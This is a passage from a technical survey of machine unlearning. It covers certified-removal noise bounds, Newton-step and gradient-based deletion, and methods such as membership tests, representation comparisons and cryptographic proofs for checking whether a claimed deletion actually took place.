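*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) instead compares two runs of the same pipeline. One run trains on all the data and then deletes the forget set. The other trains on the retain set and then applies the unlearning procedure with nothing to delete. Both runs add noise at the end, so training can stay deterministic. But the reference is now the output of the second run rather than the retrained model itself. A procedure that always returned all-zero parameters would satisfy this definition with ε = 0, so accuracy needs a separate guarantee.

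With either reference, the guarantee covers only what someone can learn from the unlearned model alone. Someone who kept a copy of the original model could compare the two. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) cites attacks that recover deleted or retained data this way.

### Why a small remaining difference needs noise

A model can have a small verification error and still reveal that a deleted point was in its training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear regression in which training point i has a 1 in input i and zeros elsewhere. With a penalty on large weights, the model gives input i a nonzero weight only if point i was in the training data. Suppose an unlearning procedure reduces this weight from 3 to 0.001. The verification error is tiny, but anyone who sees that the weight isn't zero can tell that the model was trained on point i.

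Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would solve this problem. The retrained model's weight would be 0 plus noise and the unlearned model's 0.001 plus noise, and a single published value could hardly distinguish them. More generally, suppose the unlearned and reference parameters differ by at most Δ before the noise. Adding independent normal noise to every parameter gives (ε, δ)-unlearning, for ε up to 1, if its standard deviation is

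σ = (Δ/ε)√(2 ln(1.25/δ))

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7Δ. This is enough because the ratio of the two probability densities at the published parameters rarely exceeds e^0.5. The ratio measures how much more likely those parameters are under one explanation than the other. Its logarithm is normally distributed, with mean Δ²/(2σ²), about 0.005 here, and standard deviation Δ/σ, about 0.10. For the ratio to exceed e^0.5, its logarithm must be almost five standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in a million draws.

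Only the noise along the line between the two models hides their difference. But the direction of that line depends on the deleted data, so the operator adds noise in every direction. The noise vector has a length of about σ√d, which grows with the number of parameters d even if Δ stays the same.

### Correct, bound and add noise

The standard method is to move the parameters towards those of the retrained model, prove a bound Δ on the remaining distance, and add noise in proportion to Δ. A more accurate correction allows less noise only if it also lowers the bound that can be proved.

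Suppose 100,000 points remain after the deletion of k = 100. No gradient is longer than L = 1, and the Hessian changes by at most M = 1 per unit of distance. If the operator skips the correction, the remaining distance is the whole parameter shift, which the earlier worst-case bound limits to

kL/((n − k)λ)

If the operator takes a Newton step, the change in the Hessian along the way causes an error in the gradient of at most M/2 times the squared shift. Dividing by λ converts this into a distance, so the bound becomes

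k²L²M/(2(n − k)²λ³)

| λ | Correction | Bound on the remaining distance | Noise per parameter, σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 0.01 | 0.097 |
| 0.1 | Newton step | 0.0005 | 0.0048 |
| 0.01 | None | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | Newton step | 0.5 | 4.8 |

At λ = 0.1, the Newton step reduces the noise by a factor of 20. At λ = 0.01, it makes the bound five times larger, so the guarantee is weaker than it would be without the correction. The bounds with and without the step are equal when λ is √(kLM/(2(n − k))), or about 0.022. A second Newton step, which Zou and colleagues need when d is comparable to n, reduces the bound to about 0.000001 at λ = 0.1 but raises it to 12.5 at λ = 0.01.

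The Newton step may still have brought the model much closer to the retrained one than this bound guarantees. Rubinstein and Hopkins proved error rates for logistic regression that are far below the bound, but their proof requires assumptions about how the data are generated, while this certificate has to hold for every dataset that satisfies the limits on L, M and λ.

Even the smallest noise in the table can damage the model. In a model with 10,000 parameters, noise of 0.0048 per parameter has a total length of about 0.48, which is 48 times the largest shift the deletion could have caused.

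### Certified removal and its budget

Guo and colleagues developed their method for linear models such as logistic regression. They put the noise into the training loss by drawing a random vector b before training and adding bᵀθ to the summed loss. After a deletion, they take a Newton step towards the new minimum. The step usually ends slightly short of it, leaving a small gradient u, which they call the gradient residual.

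The same parameters would be the exact minimum if the random vector had been b − u. If u is short compared with the spread of b, the vectors b and b − u are almost equally likely, so an observer can't tell whether the model came from a Newton step or from retraining. The certificate therefore requires a bound on the length of u, but not the distance to the retrained model.

For logistic regression with input vectors of length at most 1, the worst-case bound on u after one deletion is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). Guo and colleagues also derive a bound from the actual data and Newton step. On MNIST, this bound was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case bound, though still well above the true residual.

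Each deletion uses up part of a fixed budget. If the entries of b have standard deviation σ, the bounds on all the residuals may add up to at most

σε/√(2 ln(1.5/δ))

With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the budget is about 2.3. If an average deletion uses 0.001, the operator can process about 2,300 deletions before retraining with a new b. In the worst case, the total used grows linearly with the number of deletions if the operator handles them one at a time. It grows quadratically if one Newton step removes them all, because that step doesn't update the Hessian after each deletion.

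In a model that classified handwritten 3s and 8s, removing oddly shaped digits required the largest parameter updates, and removing typical ones required the smallest. The largest experiment used a million photographs of scenes, with features from a network trained on other images. Adding enough noise to support over 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. The model has the lower accuracy from the start, even if nobody requests a deletion.

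In least-squares regression, the Newton step is exact and needs no noise if training has reached the minimum. Benarroch and colleagues tested the case where it has not, using a ridge regression trained by gradient descent. After 1,000 training steps, the Newton certificate had an ε of about 4,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. It became competitive with their own method only after at least 5,000 steps.

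### How many points an operator can delete

Sekhari and colleagues also use a Newton step, but they add the noise to the finished parameters and do not need the retain set at deletion time. The operator stores the Hessian of the full training loss, subtracts the forget set's contribution and uses the result to compute the step. For a model with d parameters, storing the Hessian takes on the order of d² numbers, however large the training set is.

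Unlearning often requires some stored information. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove limits on the accuracy of procedures that receive only the trained model and the forget set. These limits arise because different datasets can produce the same model but require different results after the same deletion. For example, {1, 5, 9} and {4, 5, 9} both have median 5, but deleting the 9 changes the median to 3 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. A procedure that receives only the 5 and the 9 can't determine which answer is correct.

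To measure how certification affects a model's performance, Sekhari and colleagues define the deletion capacity as the largest number of deletions, k, for which the expected test loss stays within 0.01 of the lowest possible value, even if an adversary chooses which points to delete.

Exact retraining also has a limited capacity. Suppose the data are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and the model predicts their mean with squared error as the loss. The best prediction is 0.5, and predicting θ raises the expected loss by (θ − 0.5)². If an adversary deletes only 1s until a sixth of the data is gone, the retrained model predicts 0.4, which raises the expected loss by 0.01. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems no procedure can delete more than a fixed fraction of the training points and keep the loss low, even with access to all the retained data.

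The noise lowers the capacity further as the number of parameters grows. If L, M, λ, ε and δ are constant, then without a correction σ grows in proportion to k/n. The noise vector then has a length of about k√d/n, which stays small as long as k is well below n/√d. After a Newton step, σ grows in proportion to k²/n², and the limit rises to about n/d^(1/4). With n = 1,000,000 points and d = 10,000 parameters, the limits are 10,000 and 100,000 deletions, ignoring constants.

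Sekhari and colleagues prove these capacities, up to logarithmic factors, for differential privacy and for their own method. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for procedures based on differential privacy.

### Descent-to-Delete

Descent-to-Delete, which Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Saeed Sharifi-Malvajerdi published in 2021, replaces the Newton step with ordinary gradient descent. It starts from the original parameters, takes a fixed number of gradient steps on the retained loss and then adds noise. If the curvature of that loss lies between λ and β everywhere, and the step size is 2/(λ + β), each step multiplies the distance to the retrained model by at most

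γ = (β − λ)/(β + λ)

The bound after I steps is therefore γ^I times the bound on the original shift. Suppose β = 1 in the earlier example. At λ = 0.1, γ is 0.82, and 15 steps reduce the bound from 0.01 to the 0.0005 that the Newton step achieved. At λ = 0.01, γ is 0.98, and reducing the bound from 0.1 to 0.0005 takes 265 steps, each of which uses the whole retain set. This is slow, but every step reduces the bound, whereas the Newton step increased it at this λ.

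Extra steps can also offset the effect of having many parameters. With 10,000 parameters, the noise vector is 100 times as long as the noise on one parameter, but at λ = 0.1, another 23 steps reduce the bound by the same factor. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) proves that gradient descent can achieve a deletion capacity proportional to n that does not fall as d grows, if the forget set comes from the same distribution as the rest of the data.

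### Calibrating the noise to the retain set

All the bounds so far use a λ that holds for every possible dataset, which often means the small λ that the penalty alone provides. Heinzler and colleagues argue that unlearning does not require this worst case. They compare three kinds of sensitivity for changes of up to k records:

- **Global sensitivity** is the largest change in the result between any two datasets that differ in at most k records.
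- **Local sensitivity** is the largest change between one given dataset and any dataset that differs from it in at most k records.
- **Retain sensitivity** is the largest change that adding up to k records to a given retain set could cause.

The median of numbers between 0 and 100 shows the difference between local and global sensitivity. Dataset A contains four 0s and three 100s, and dataset B contains four 0s and two 100s. Both have median 0. Adding another 100 to A moves its median to 50, so A has a local sensitivity of 50 for one record. No single addition or removal changes the median of B, so its local sensitivity is 0. The median's global sensitivity is 50.

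Differential privacy has to hide whether the dataset was A or B, which differ in one record. If the noise were scaled to the local sensitivity, the published result for B would be exactly 0, while the result for A would contain noise with a standard deviation of about 480. The amount of noise would reveal the dataset, so both results must contain noise scaled to the global sensitivity.

Suppose someone asks to delete one of the 100s from A. The retain set is B, and the reference run also starts from B. No added record could change B's median, so the retain sensitivity is 0. Both runs return 0, so the result can't reveal that a deletion took place. The noise level may depend on the retain set because both runs share it, but the noise may then reveal something about the retained records, which (ε, δ)-unlearning does not protect.

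For models with a strongly convex loss, retain sensitivity lets the operator replace λ with λ_R, the smallest curvature of the loss on the actual retain set. This multiplies the bound on the shift by λ/λ_R and the bound after a Newton step by (λ/λ_R)³. If the penalty contributes a curvature of only 0.01 in the earlier example, but the retained data raise the smallest curvature to 0.1, the bound without a correction falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The bound after a Newton step falls from 0.5 to 0.0005, so the step again improves on making no correction.

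The gain depends on the data. In logistic regression, λ_R is at least λ plus a constant times the smallest eigenvalue of the average of x_i x_iᵀ. If the inputs and the parameter vector have length at most 1, the constant is about 0.2. Heinzler and colleagues reduced MNIST images to between 15 and 50 random combinations of pixels. The smallest eigenvalue was 0.0251 with 15 combinations and 0.0002 with 50. For λ = 0.0001, the bound on the shift is therefore 50 times smaller than with λ alone when there are 15 combinations, but only 1.4 times smaller when there are 50.

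They then trained logistic regression to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and certified deletions at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹. With small penalties, noise based on global sensitivity reduced accuracy almost to chance for both Descent-to-Delete and the Newton step. Noise based on retain sensitivity often gave nearly the accuracy of retraining. But for squared loss with 50 inputs and a small penalty, 1,000 steps of Descent-to-Delete were not enough to recover the retrained model's accuracy, even with this noise.

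Retain sensitivity can also strengthen the guarantee of an existing differentially private model. Suppose the model's noise gives ε = 1 for one record, and so ε = 5 for five records under the usual rule for groups. If the retain sensitivity is at most a tenth of the global sensitivity, the model satisfies unlearning with ε = 0.5 for those five records without any update. Leaving the model unchanged also avoids publishing a second model that someone could compare with the first.

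To use retain sensitivity, the operator needs the full retain set and a way to calculate its smallest curvature. Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently for large models. For the original MNIST images, the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, so the approach helps little unless the operator first reduces the number of inputs.

### Calibrating the noise to the deleted point

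Benarroch and colleagues let the noise depend on the deleted point as well. They base the noise on their bound for the gap between coupled runs, which is the weighted sum of the point's gradient lengths described earlier. The operator only has to keep a running total of this sum, N_i, for each training point.

To delete the point, the operator takes K more gradient steps on the retain set and adds noise at each. As in training, each step multiplies the gap by at most c, which leaves a gap of at most c^K N_i. Later steps also shrink earlier noise, so the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of

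σ√(2η(1 + c² + c⁴ + … + c^(2K−2)))

per parameter. The operator chooses σ so that the remaining gap is small enough relative to this noise. For a smooth convex loss, training itself can be free of noise, and the model loses accuracy only when someone requests a deletion.

For several points, the sum of their totals is a valid bound. If the operator knows in advance which records belong together, for instance because they come from one person, it is better to keep a running total for the group, because this uses the length of the summed gradient, in which gradients that point in different directions partly cancel.

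The main experiment used ridge regression to predict how far objects in photographs were from the camera. The model had 1,537 parameters and 38,400 training points, each describing a small patch of an image. Training was noisy, so the gradient bounds held with high probability instead of certainty. The tenfold range of noise mentioned earlier came from five training points that varied from easy to hard to delete. Across all training points, the noise needed for an individual point was typically 11 times smaller than a uniform level that would cover every point.

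At ε = 0.1, the typical prediction error after unlearning was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the five points, compared with 4.5 metres when the same method used one worst-case bound for every point.

The guarantee is weaker than the standard one because it covers only a single deletion request and assumes that both runs use the same noise level, although the level depends on the deleted point. Someone who learns the noise level can therefore infer how much that point influenced training. Benarroch and colleagues prove that hiding the level completely would require almost the worst-case noise for nearly every request, which would cancel the benefit of adapting the noise to the deleted point.

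As a compromise, they suggest rounding the noise up to one of a few levels fixed in advance. If each level is twice the one below, seven levels cover all the training points in the experiment. The choice of level then reveals less than three bits of information about the request, and no deletion gets more than twice the noise it needs.

### Certificates for neural networks

The simplest approach is to certify only the last layer. If the rest of the network was trained on public data that nobody can ask to delete, certified removal applies directly to the last layer, which is a linear model. Guo and colleagues used this approach for the scene photographs. If the earlier layers were also trained on private data, the operator can train them with differential privacy, and the total ε and δ are the sums of the values for the two parts.

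They tested this combination on photographs of house numbers, adding enough noise to allow ten deletions. At a total ε of about 0.1, the combined model was 71.2% accurate, while a network trained entirely with differential privacy reached 22.7%. Deleting a point took 0.27 seconds, compared with more than an hour and a half for retraining.

Certifying a deletion is harder for a whole network because its loss is not convex, so no λ limits how far the deletion can move the parameters. Siqiao Mu and Diego Klabjan's Rewind-to-Delete (2025) returns to an earlier checkpoint and resumes training on the retain set. Benarroch and colleagues explain that an earlier checkpoint depends less on the deleted point.

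The recursion for coupled runs gives a rough idea of how much this helps in the worst case. Suppose every step uses all the data, no gradient is longer than L and no curvature exceeds β in size. Each step then multiplies the existing gap by at most 1 + ηβ and adds at most 2ηkL/n. If the operator repeats the last K of T steps on the retain set, the final gap is at most

(2kL/(nβ)) · ((1 + ηβ)^T − (1 + ηβ)^K)

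For 100 deletions from about 100,000 points, with L = 1, β = 10 and T = 100, this gives:

| Share of training repeated | Bound with η = 0.001 | Bound with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00034 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 0.00021 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 0.00005 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

With the smaller learning rate, even the model without a correction needs little noise. With the larger one, repeating half the training hardly changes the bound, because any gap at the checkpoint could still grow during the repeated steps. Hiding a gap of 2.7 at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 26 on each parameter, which would make most networks unusable. Real training runs are much longer than 100 steps, so the worst-case bound soon becomes too large to be useful unless the learning rate is very small.

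The assumptions are also hard to check. An operator can enforce a limit on the gradients by shortening any that exceed it, but the limit β has to hold everywhere along both paths. A network with ReLU units has no finite β, because its gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off.

Another approach adds noise during further training on the retain set. In 2025, Anastasia Koloskova and colleagues certified this approach using the hockey-stick divergence, which is the smallest δ that satisfies the unlearning inequality for a given ε. When two models go through the same noisy step, the divergence between them cannot grow, whatever the shape of the loss. If their parameters also stay within a bounded region, each step reduces the divergence by at least a fixed factor.

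In a simple version of the argument, ε = 0, and at each step the operator moves the parameters back into a ball of radius r, then adds noise with standard deviation σ. Two models in the ball are at most 2r apart, so the noise multiplies δ by at most 2Φ(r/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Noise per parameter, σ | Factor per step | Steps until δ falls from 1 to 0.00001 |
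|---|---|---|
| r | 0.68 | About 30 |
| r/2 | 0.95 | About 250 |
| r/4 | 0.99994 | About 180,000 |

This works for any loss, but halving the noise can multiply the number of steps by several hundred. In a network with a million parameters, noise of r/4 per parameter has a total length of 250r, far larger than the ball that contains the trained model. A larger ε would reduce the noise. A proof that the two models start close together would too, but it again requires a bound on the parameter shift. Benarroch and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to extending their point-by-point certificates to deep networks, because they cannot yet control how a deleted point's effect develops during non-convex training.

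## Checking whether a claimed deletion took place

A certificate describes an unlearning procedure, but someone who asks for a deletion usually has only the developer's word that the procedure ran. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the available checks into behavioural ones, which use a model's responses to inputs, and parametric ones, which use its parameters. Parametric checks are usually more reliable but require more computation and more access to the model, so the checks a person can run depend on the access the developer gives them.

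| Who | Access | What they can test |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Outputs of the released model | Whether the model treats deleted records differently from records it never used |
| Auditor with the weights | Parameters of the original and unlearned models, and the deleted data | How the update changed the model's internal response to the deleted data |
| Developer | Also the retain set, training code and logs | Whether the unlearned model resembles retrained ones, and whether the procedure works when repeated |

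An auditor who also receives the retain set and the training code can run the developer's tests too.

### Tests that use only outputs

An outsider can check a claimed deletion with a membership inference test. The test scores each record, for instance by the model's loss on it, and compares the scores of deleted records with those of records the model never trained on. The usual summary is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen record from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen record from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores don't separate the groups, and many evaluators treat this as evidence of forgetting.

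In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) used retraining to test that interpretation. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. The retrained models had never been fine-tuned on those 200 deleted records, so a valid test should give an AUC near 0.5. The AUC was near 0.5 on ArxivMIA, a benchmark of scientific texts, but on BookMIA, a benchmark of book excerpts, it was 0.122 for Llama and 0.257 for Qwen.

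The BookMIA comparison was probably unfair, because the base models had probably seen the books containing the deleted excerpts during pretraining, but not the books containing the comparison excerpts. When Gulati and Wunder compared the deleted records with unused records from the same pool, Qwen's AUC rose to 0.523. A badly chosen comparison group can therefore make a perfect deletion look like a failure, and could also hide a failed one.

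Damage to a model can produce an AUC of 0.5 too. Gulati and Wunder therefore accept an unlearned model only if it meets three further conditions:

- The loss on the deleted records has moved at least half as far as retraining would have moved it.
- The loss on the retained records has moved by at most a fifth of that amount.
- Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, has risen by at most 10%.

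No configuration of the three approximate unlearning methods tried on the Llama model with ArxivMIA met all the conditions. Some unlearned models passed the membership test alone, although they had become much worse at predicting the retained text. This fits the weak link between membership scores and verification error in the earlier experiments on image networks.

*SMI* (2026) makes a related criticism of membership tests and proposes estimating what share of the forget set still looks like training data. If training records average 1 on some feature, unused records average 0 and the forget set averages 0.3, the estimate is 30%. The method doesn't require training extra models, but it does need suitable groups to compare.

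Data owners can make output tests stronger by marking their data before training. A common approach is to add samples with a hidden pattern and a chosen label, then later check whether the model still responds to the pattern. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SMS* that this can confirm only the removal of the marked samples. After approximate unlearning, the model's response to marked samples fades much faster than its accuracy on the owner's genuine samples. They instead embed a secret seed in the genuine samples and train the model to represent it. The developer has to add this task to the original training, so the method can't be used on models that have already been trained.

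Output tests also cover only the inputs that someone tries. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, compared unlearned and retrained image classifiers on slightly altered versions of the deleted images. For more than 7% of the deleted CIFAR-10 images, the unlearned model recognised the altered versions better than the retrained model did. They also prove that certified models can disagree in this way, but the probability that their theorem guarantees is at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 1 in 20,000, so the theorem gives little reason to doubt a certificate that strong.

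Tests of language models can also miss data that some prompts would retrieve. In an experiment in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), a standard memorisation test indicated that a planted secret was gone after unlearning, but one prompt still retrieved it every time.

### Comparing the parameters with those of retrained models

The most direct check is to compare the unlearned model with models retrained on the retain set. The developer, or an auditor with the same access, retrains several times with different random seeds and measures how much the resulting models differ from one another. The unlearned model should fall within this range of variation, and the original model should fall outside it.

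In the five-number example, the original mean is 10, the retrained mean is 5, and two unlearning procedures return 5.2 and 14.8. Suppose training is slightly random, so that retrained models vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then 5.2 is within the spread, while 14.8 and the original 10 are far outside it. If the standard deviation were 10 instead, all three would be within the spread, and the check could not distinguish the good procedure from the bad one or from doing nothing.

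| | Unlearned model within the spread | Unlearned model outside the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Original outside | The result is consistent with a successful deletion | Some influence remains, or the update changed something else |
| Original within | The check can't show whether anything happened | The update moved the model away from where retraining leads |

The distance from the original to the unlearned model can't replace this comparison, since it is 4.8 for both procedures. Even a second neural network trained on the same data can be far from the first. Gulati and Wunder call this second model a null refit and use it to measure how much change to expect without deletion. As another control, they continue training on 200 new records, because routine updates also change a model.

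The number of retrained models limits how low the check's false-alarm rate can be. If the deletion worked perfectly, the unlearned model is like one more draw from the retrained distribution. With m retrained models, it has a 1/(m + 1) chance of being the most extreme of the group in a given direction. A check that flags the model when it is the most extreme therefore needs at least 19 retrained models to limit false alarms to 5%, and at least 99 to limit them to 1%. This calculation doesn't assume any particular shape for the distribution.

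When a model has many parameters, Euclidean distance is a poor way to measure the spread of retrained models. Suppose a network has a million parameters, and each varies independently between retrained models with a standard deviation of 0.01. Two retrained models are then about 14.14 apart. Now suppose the deleted data moved the original model by 0.03 in one direction, which is three standard deviations along that direction. This increases its distance from a typical retrained model by only about 0.00003, while such distances vary by about 0.01 from pair to pair, so the random differences along all the other directions hide the shift.

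A better test measures the parameters only along the direction of the expected shift. If v is a unit vector in that direction, the test compares vᵀθ for the model in question with vᵀθ for the retrained models. The auditor can estimate v with a Newton step or a coupled run. For neural networks, the auditor must first align the hidden units, and the estimated direction may be wrong.

### How large a shift the test can detect

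Even if the auditor knows the direction and size of the shift exactly, run-to-run variation limits what a single model can reveal. Suppose the values of vᵀθ for retrained models follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Models that still contain the full influence of the deleted data follow the same distribution, moved by a known amount Δ. To keep false alarms at 5%, the auditor raises an alarm only if a model lies more than 1.645σ from the retrained mean in the direction of the influence. The probability of detecting the influence is then

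Φ(Δ/σ − 1.645)

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Averaging m independent models divides the standard deviation by √m, so it has the same effect as multiplying Δ/σ by √m.

| Δ/σ | Chance of detection from one model | Models to average for a 91% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 900 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 36 |
| 1 | 26% | 9 |
| 2 | 64% | 3 |
| 3 | 91% | 1 |

At Δ/σ = 0.1, the test detects the influence 6% of the time, barely above its 5% false alarm rate. The auditor would need about 900 independent runs to reach the same power as at Δ/σ = 3. A released model comes from only one run, and examining it again gives the same parameters. The developer could repeat training and unlearning 900 times, but this would test the procedure rather than the released model.

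A developer who kept the initial parameters and the data order can reduce σ by reusing both in every run. This helps only if training is stable, because a tiny change early in training can lead a network to a different solution.

Ye (2026), in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, ran a check of this kind on models small enough to retrain in 3 to 18 minutes. The models forecast how volatile the shares in the S&P 500 index will be over the next five days. The study deletes a whole calendar year, as a firm might have to when its licence for the data expires. For each setting, Ye trained ten models with the year and ten without it, and calculated

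d′ = (mean loss of the retrained models − mean loss of the original models) / pooled standard deviation

where both losses are on the deleted year. This is the ratio Δ/σ for a loss instead of a parameter. It rose with the amount that the models had memorised from the deleted year and could be small even though the retrained models had never used that year. A test that finds no trace of the data may therefore only have had too little power to find one.

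Smaller units of data were even harder to test. Ye compared the paired models on each deleted window, a stretch of one share's history with the forecast that follows it. The model trained on the window had the lower loss in at most 69% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The windows are also not independent, because all shares react to the same market. Treating them as independent typically inflated the test statistic by a factor of 1.9, equivalent to counting each observation 3.6 times.

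The result also depends on what the deletion request covers. A model can learn to forecast the value for a trading day and also use that day as an input for later forecasts. Removing every window in which the deleted year appears takes out about 25% more windows than removing only those whose forecasts fall in that year. The auditor and the developer therefore have to agree on the forget set before either can retrain.

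### Measuring the internal response to the deleted data

An auditor who has the weights but can't retrain the model can instead examine how it responds to the deleted data. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TruVRF*, do this by training the original and unlearned models a little further on chosen data. They add up the absolute changes in all the parameters and divide by the learning rate:

Σ |θ_before − θ_after| / learning rate

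The result is called model sensitivity, although it is a measured response and not the upper bound that certificates use. After one step of gradient descent, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the five-number example, the gradient for the number 30 is θ − 30, so the response to the 30 is 20 in the original model, where θ is 10, and 25 in the retrained model, where θ is 5. Training on deleted data should change a model more once those data no longer influence it.

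TruVRF uses this response in three metrics:

| Metric | Purpose | Method | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Detect whether the developer removed data from the requested class | Compare the response to that class before and after unlearning | More than 90% accurate |
| II | Estimate how many records the developer removed | Compare the change in response with that of models trained on different amounts of data | Off by 4.8% to 8.2% |
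| III | Detect whether the requested records are still in the model | Compare the unlearned model's response to those records with its response to test data | More than 90% accurate |

Metric II works because the response falls roughly linearly as the number of training examples in a class grows. Suppose that in the auditor's own models, the response rises by 2 for every 100 images removed. If it rises by 9 in the model under test, the auditor estimates that the developer removed 450 images.

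Zhou and colleagues tested the metrics on small networks trained on images of everyday objects, clothing and facial expressions. In a comparison on 1,500 samples, measuring the response took 52 seconds, while a membership inference attack took 8,110, mostly to train its shadow models. Metric II also requires shadow models, but the auditor can train them in advance and reuse them.

The assumptions are demanding. The auditor must have true copies of both models, the deleted data and suitable test data, and must not collude with the developer. Metric III also assumes that the deleted records are about as difficult as the test data. A similar assumption failed in Gulati and Wunder's BookMIA experiment.

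An accuracy of 90% may also be too low to support an accusation. Suppose that 10 of 1,010 deletion claims are false, and that a test is right 90% of the time for both honest and false claims. It would flag 9 of the false claims and 100 of the honest ones, so only about 8% of the flagged claims would be false. Gulati and Wunder make the same calculation for detectors that look for deleted records among many others.

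A newer method uses the model's internal representations, the vectors its layers compute from an input. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) argues that outputs are weak evidence of deletion because they are only the last stage of the computation and the developer controls them. A classifier's outputs can change while its earlier layers still compute the same representation of a deleted image. The paper shows that a model can pass several output tests while these representations stay unchanged.

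Their method, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), runs the same inputs through the original and unlearned models and makes four comparisons for each sample:

- which units are active
- how far the direction of the representation has moved
- which reference samples are its nearest neighbours
- how closely similar reference samples surround it.

Ordinary updates also change representations, so RUV makes the same comparisons for a matched group of retained samples. It then shuffles the labels "deleted" and "retained" many times to estimate how large a difference arises by chance. RUV accepts the deletion if at least two of the four standardised differences exceed the threshold from the shuffled data. Without the matched retained samples, accuracy in one experiment fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for deletions of whole classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for deletions of individual samples.

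RUV correctly accepted 98.9% of class deletions and 94.9% of sample deletions across three image datasets and six unlearning methods, including full retraining. The best competing test, which compares outputs before and after unlearning, was five to six percentage points less accurate. TruVRF accepted 76% to 92% of the sample deletions, depending on the dataset and the unlearning method. RUV rejected more than 99% of the models whose outputs looked unlearned but whose representations had not changed, while the output tests rejected at most about 5% of them.

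Partial deletions were harder to judge. The next experiment removed only some of the data requested for deletion before retraining the models, and RUV then checked whether all of it had been deleted.

| Share of the request carried out | Class deletions accepted | Sample deletions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 96.1% |

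RUV would therefore usually accept a deletion that left out a quarter of the requested data. It also tests whether the representations of the deleted data changed more than those of other data, not whether they match a retrained model's. A genuine deletion of a record that barely affected the model might fail the test because the record's representation would change little. The main experiments avoided this case by deleting whole classes or 10% of the samples at once.

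RUV doesn't require access to the parameters, but both models have to run in a system that exposes their intermediate layers. The auditor must also trust that this system returns the representations correctly and that the model in it is the one the public uses.

### Why final parameters cannot prove a deletion

The mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 is 10, and adding a sixth number, 10, does not change it. If a model's only parameter is the mean of all six numbers and someone asks the developer to delete the sixth, doing nothing gives the right result, because the model already equals the retrained model. But if the developer then publishes 10, no test of that value can show whether the developer recomputed the mean without the deleted number or ignored the request.

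Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different datasets can lead to the same parameters. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of an algorithm, and that a developer can at most show that it ran a suitable algorithm. This applies to certified methods too, because the certificate holds only if the developer used the certified procedure.

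Later work suggests that the problem may be less common in practice. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that, under mild assumptions, other data that could have the same effect on training as a deleted point are very rare. They conclude that false claims of deletion are detectable in principle. Their bounds apply to data drawn at random from a well-behaved distribution, but real datasets often contain copies and near-copies of the same record, so an auditor can't assume that a particular retain set contains no substitutes for the deleted point.

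Auditing the deletion process can provide evidence that the parameters cannot. One approach uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the model. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning, so an auditor can verify that the prescribed computation ran on the designated data. Another approach runs the computation inside protected hardware that can confirm which program ran.

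The main obstacle to cryptographic verification has been the amount of computation it requires. The TruVRF paper by Zhou and colleagues describes an earlier system, zkDL, that proves a training update for a network with a million parameters in under a second. At that speed, proofs for 10,000 updates would take less than three hours, but large language models have billions of parameters. The same paper lists heavy computation, poor scalability and limited generality among the weaknesses of cryptographic methods.

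A process audit also covers only the data that the parties agreed to remove. If the retain set contains an unnoticed copy of a deleted record, the retrained model will learn from that copy even if the developer follows the procedure exactly and proves every step. Finding such copies requires searching the data.

Clear evidence of a deletion can reveal private information to anyone who can compare the original and unlearned models. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) measures how well such a comparison distinguishes deleted records from retained ones, and treats good separation as a distinct requirement. None of the eleven existing methods it tested met this requirement while also forgetting well, performing well on retained data and resisting membership inference. The paper proposes training the model to produce a clear signal for auditors and hiding that signal from ordinary users. However,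 a model retrained without the deleted records might not produce such a signal, so adding one could make the unlearned model less like the retrained model it is meant to match.

### Testing the procedure by repeating it

Proof that a procedure ran is useful only if the procedure removes the data's influence. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test this by running training and unlearning many times. They divide a pool of candidate records into batches and proceed as follows:

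1. Choose half of the batches at random and add them to the training data. Leave the other half out.
2. Train the model and then unlearn the chosen batches.
3. Give the unlearned model to an auditor, who guesses which batches were in the training data and may skip uncertain ones.
4. Repeat with new random choices and count the correct guesses.

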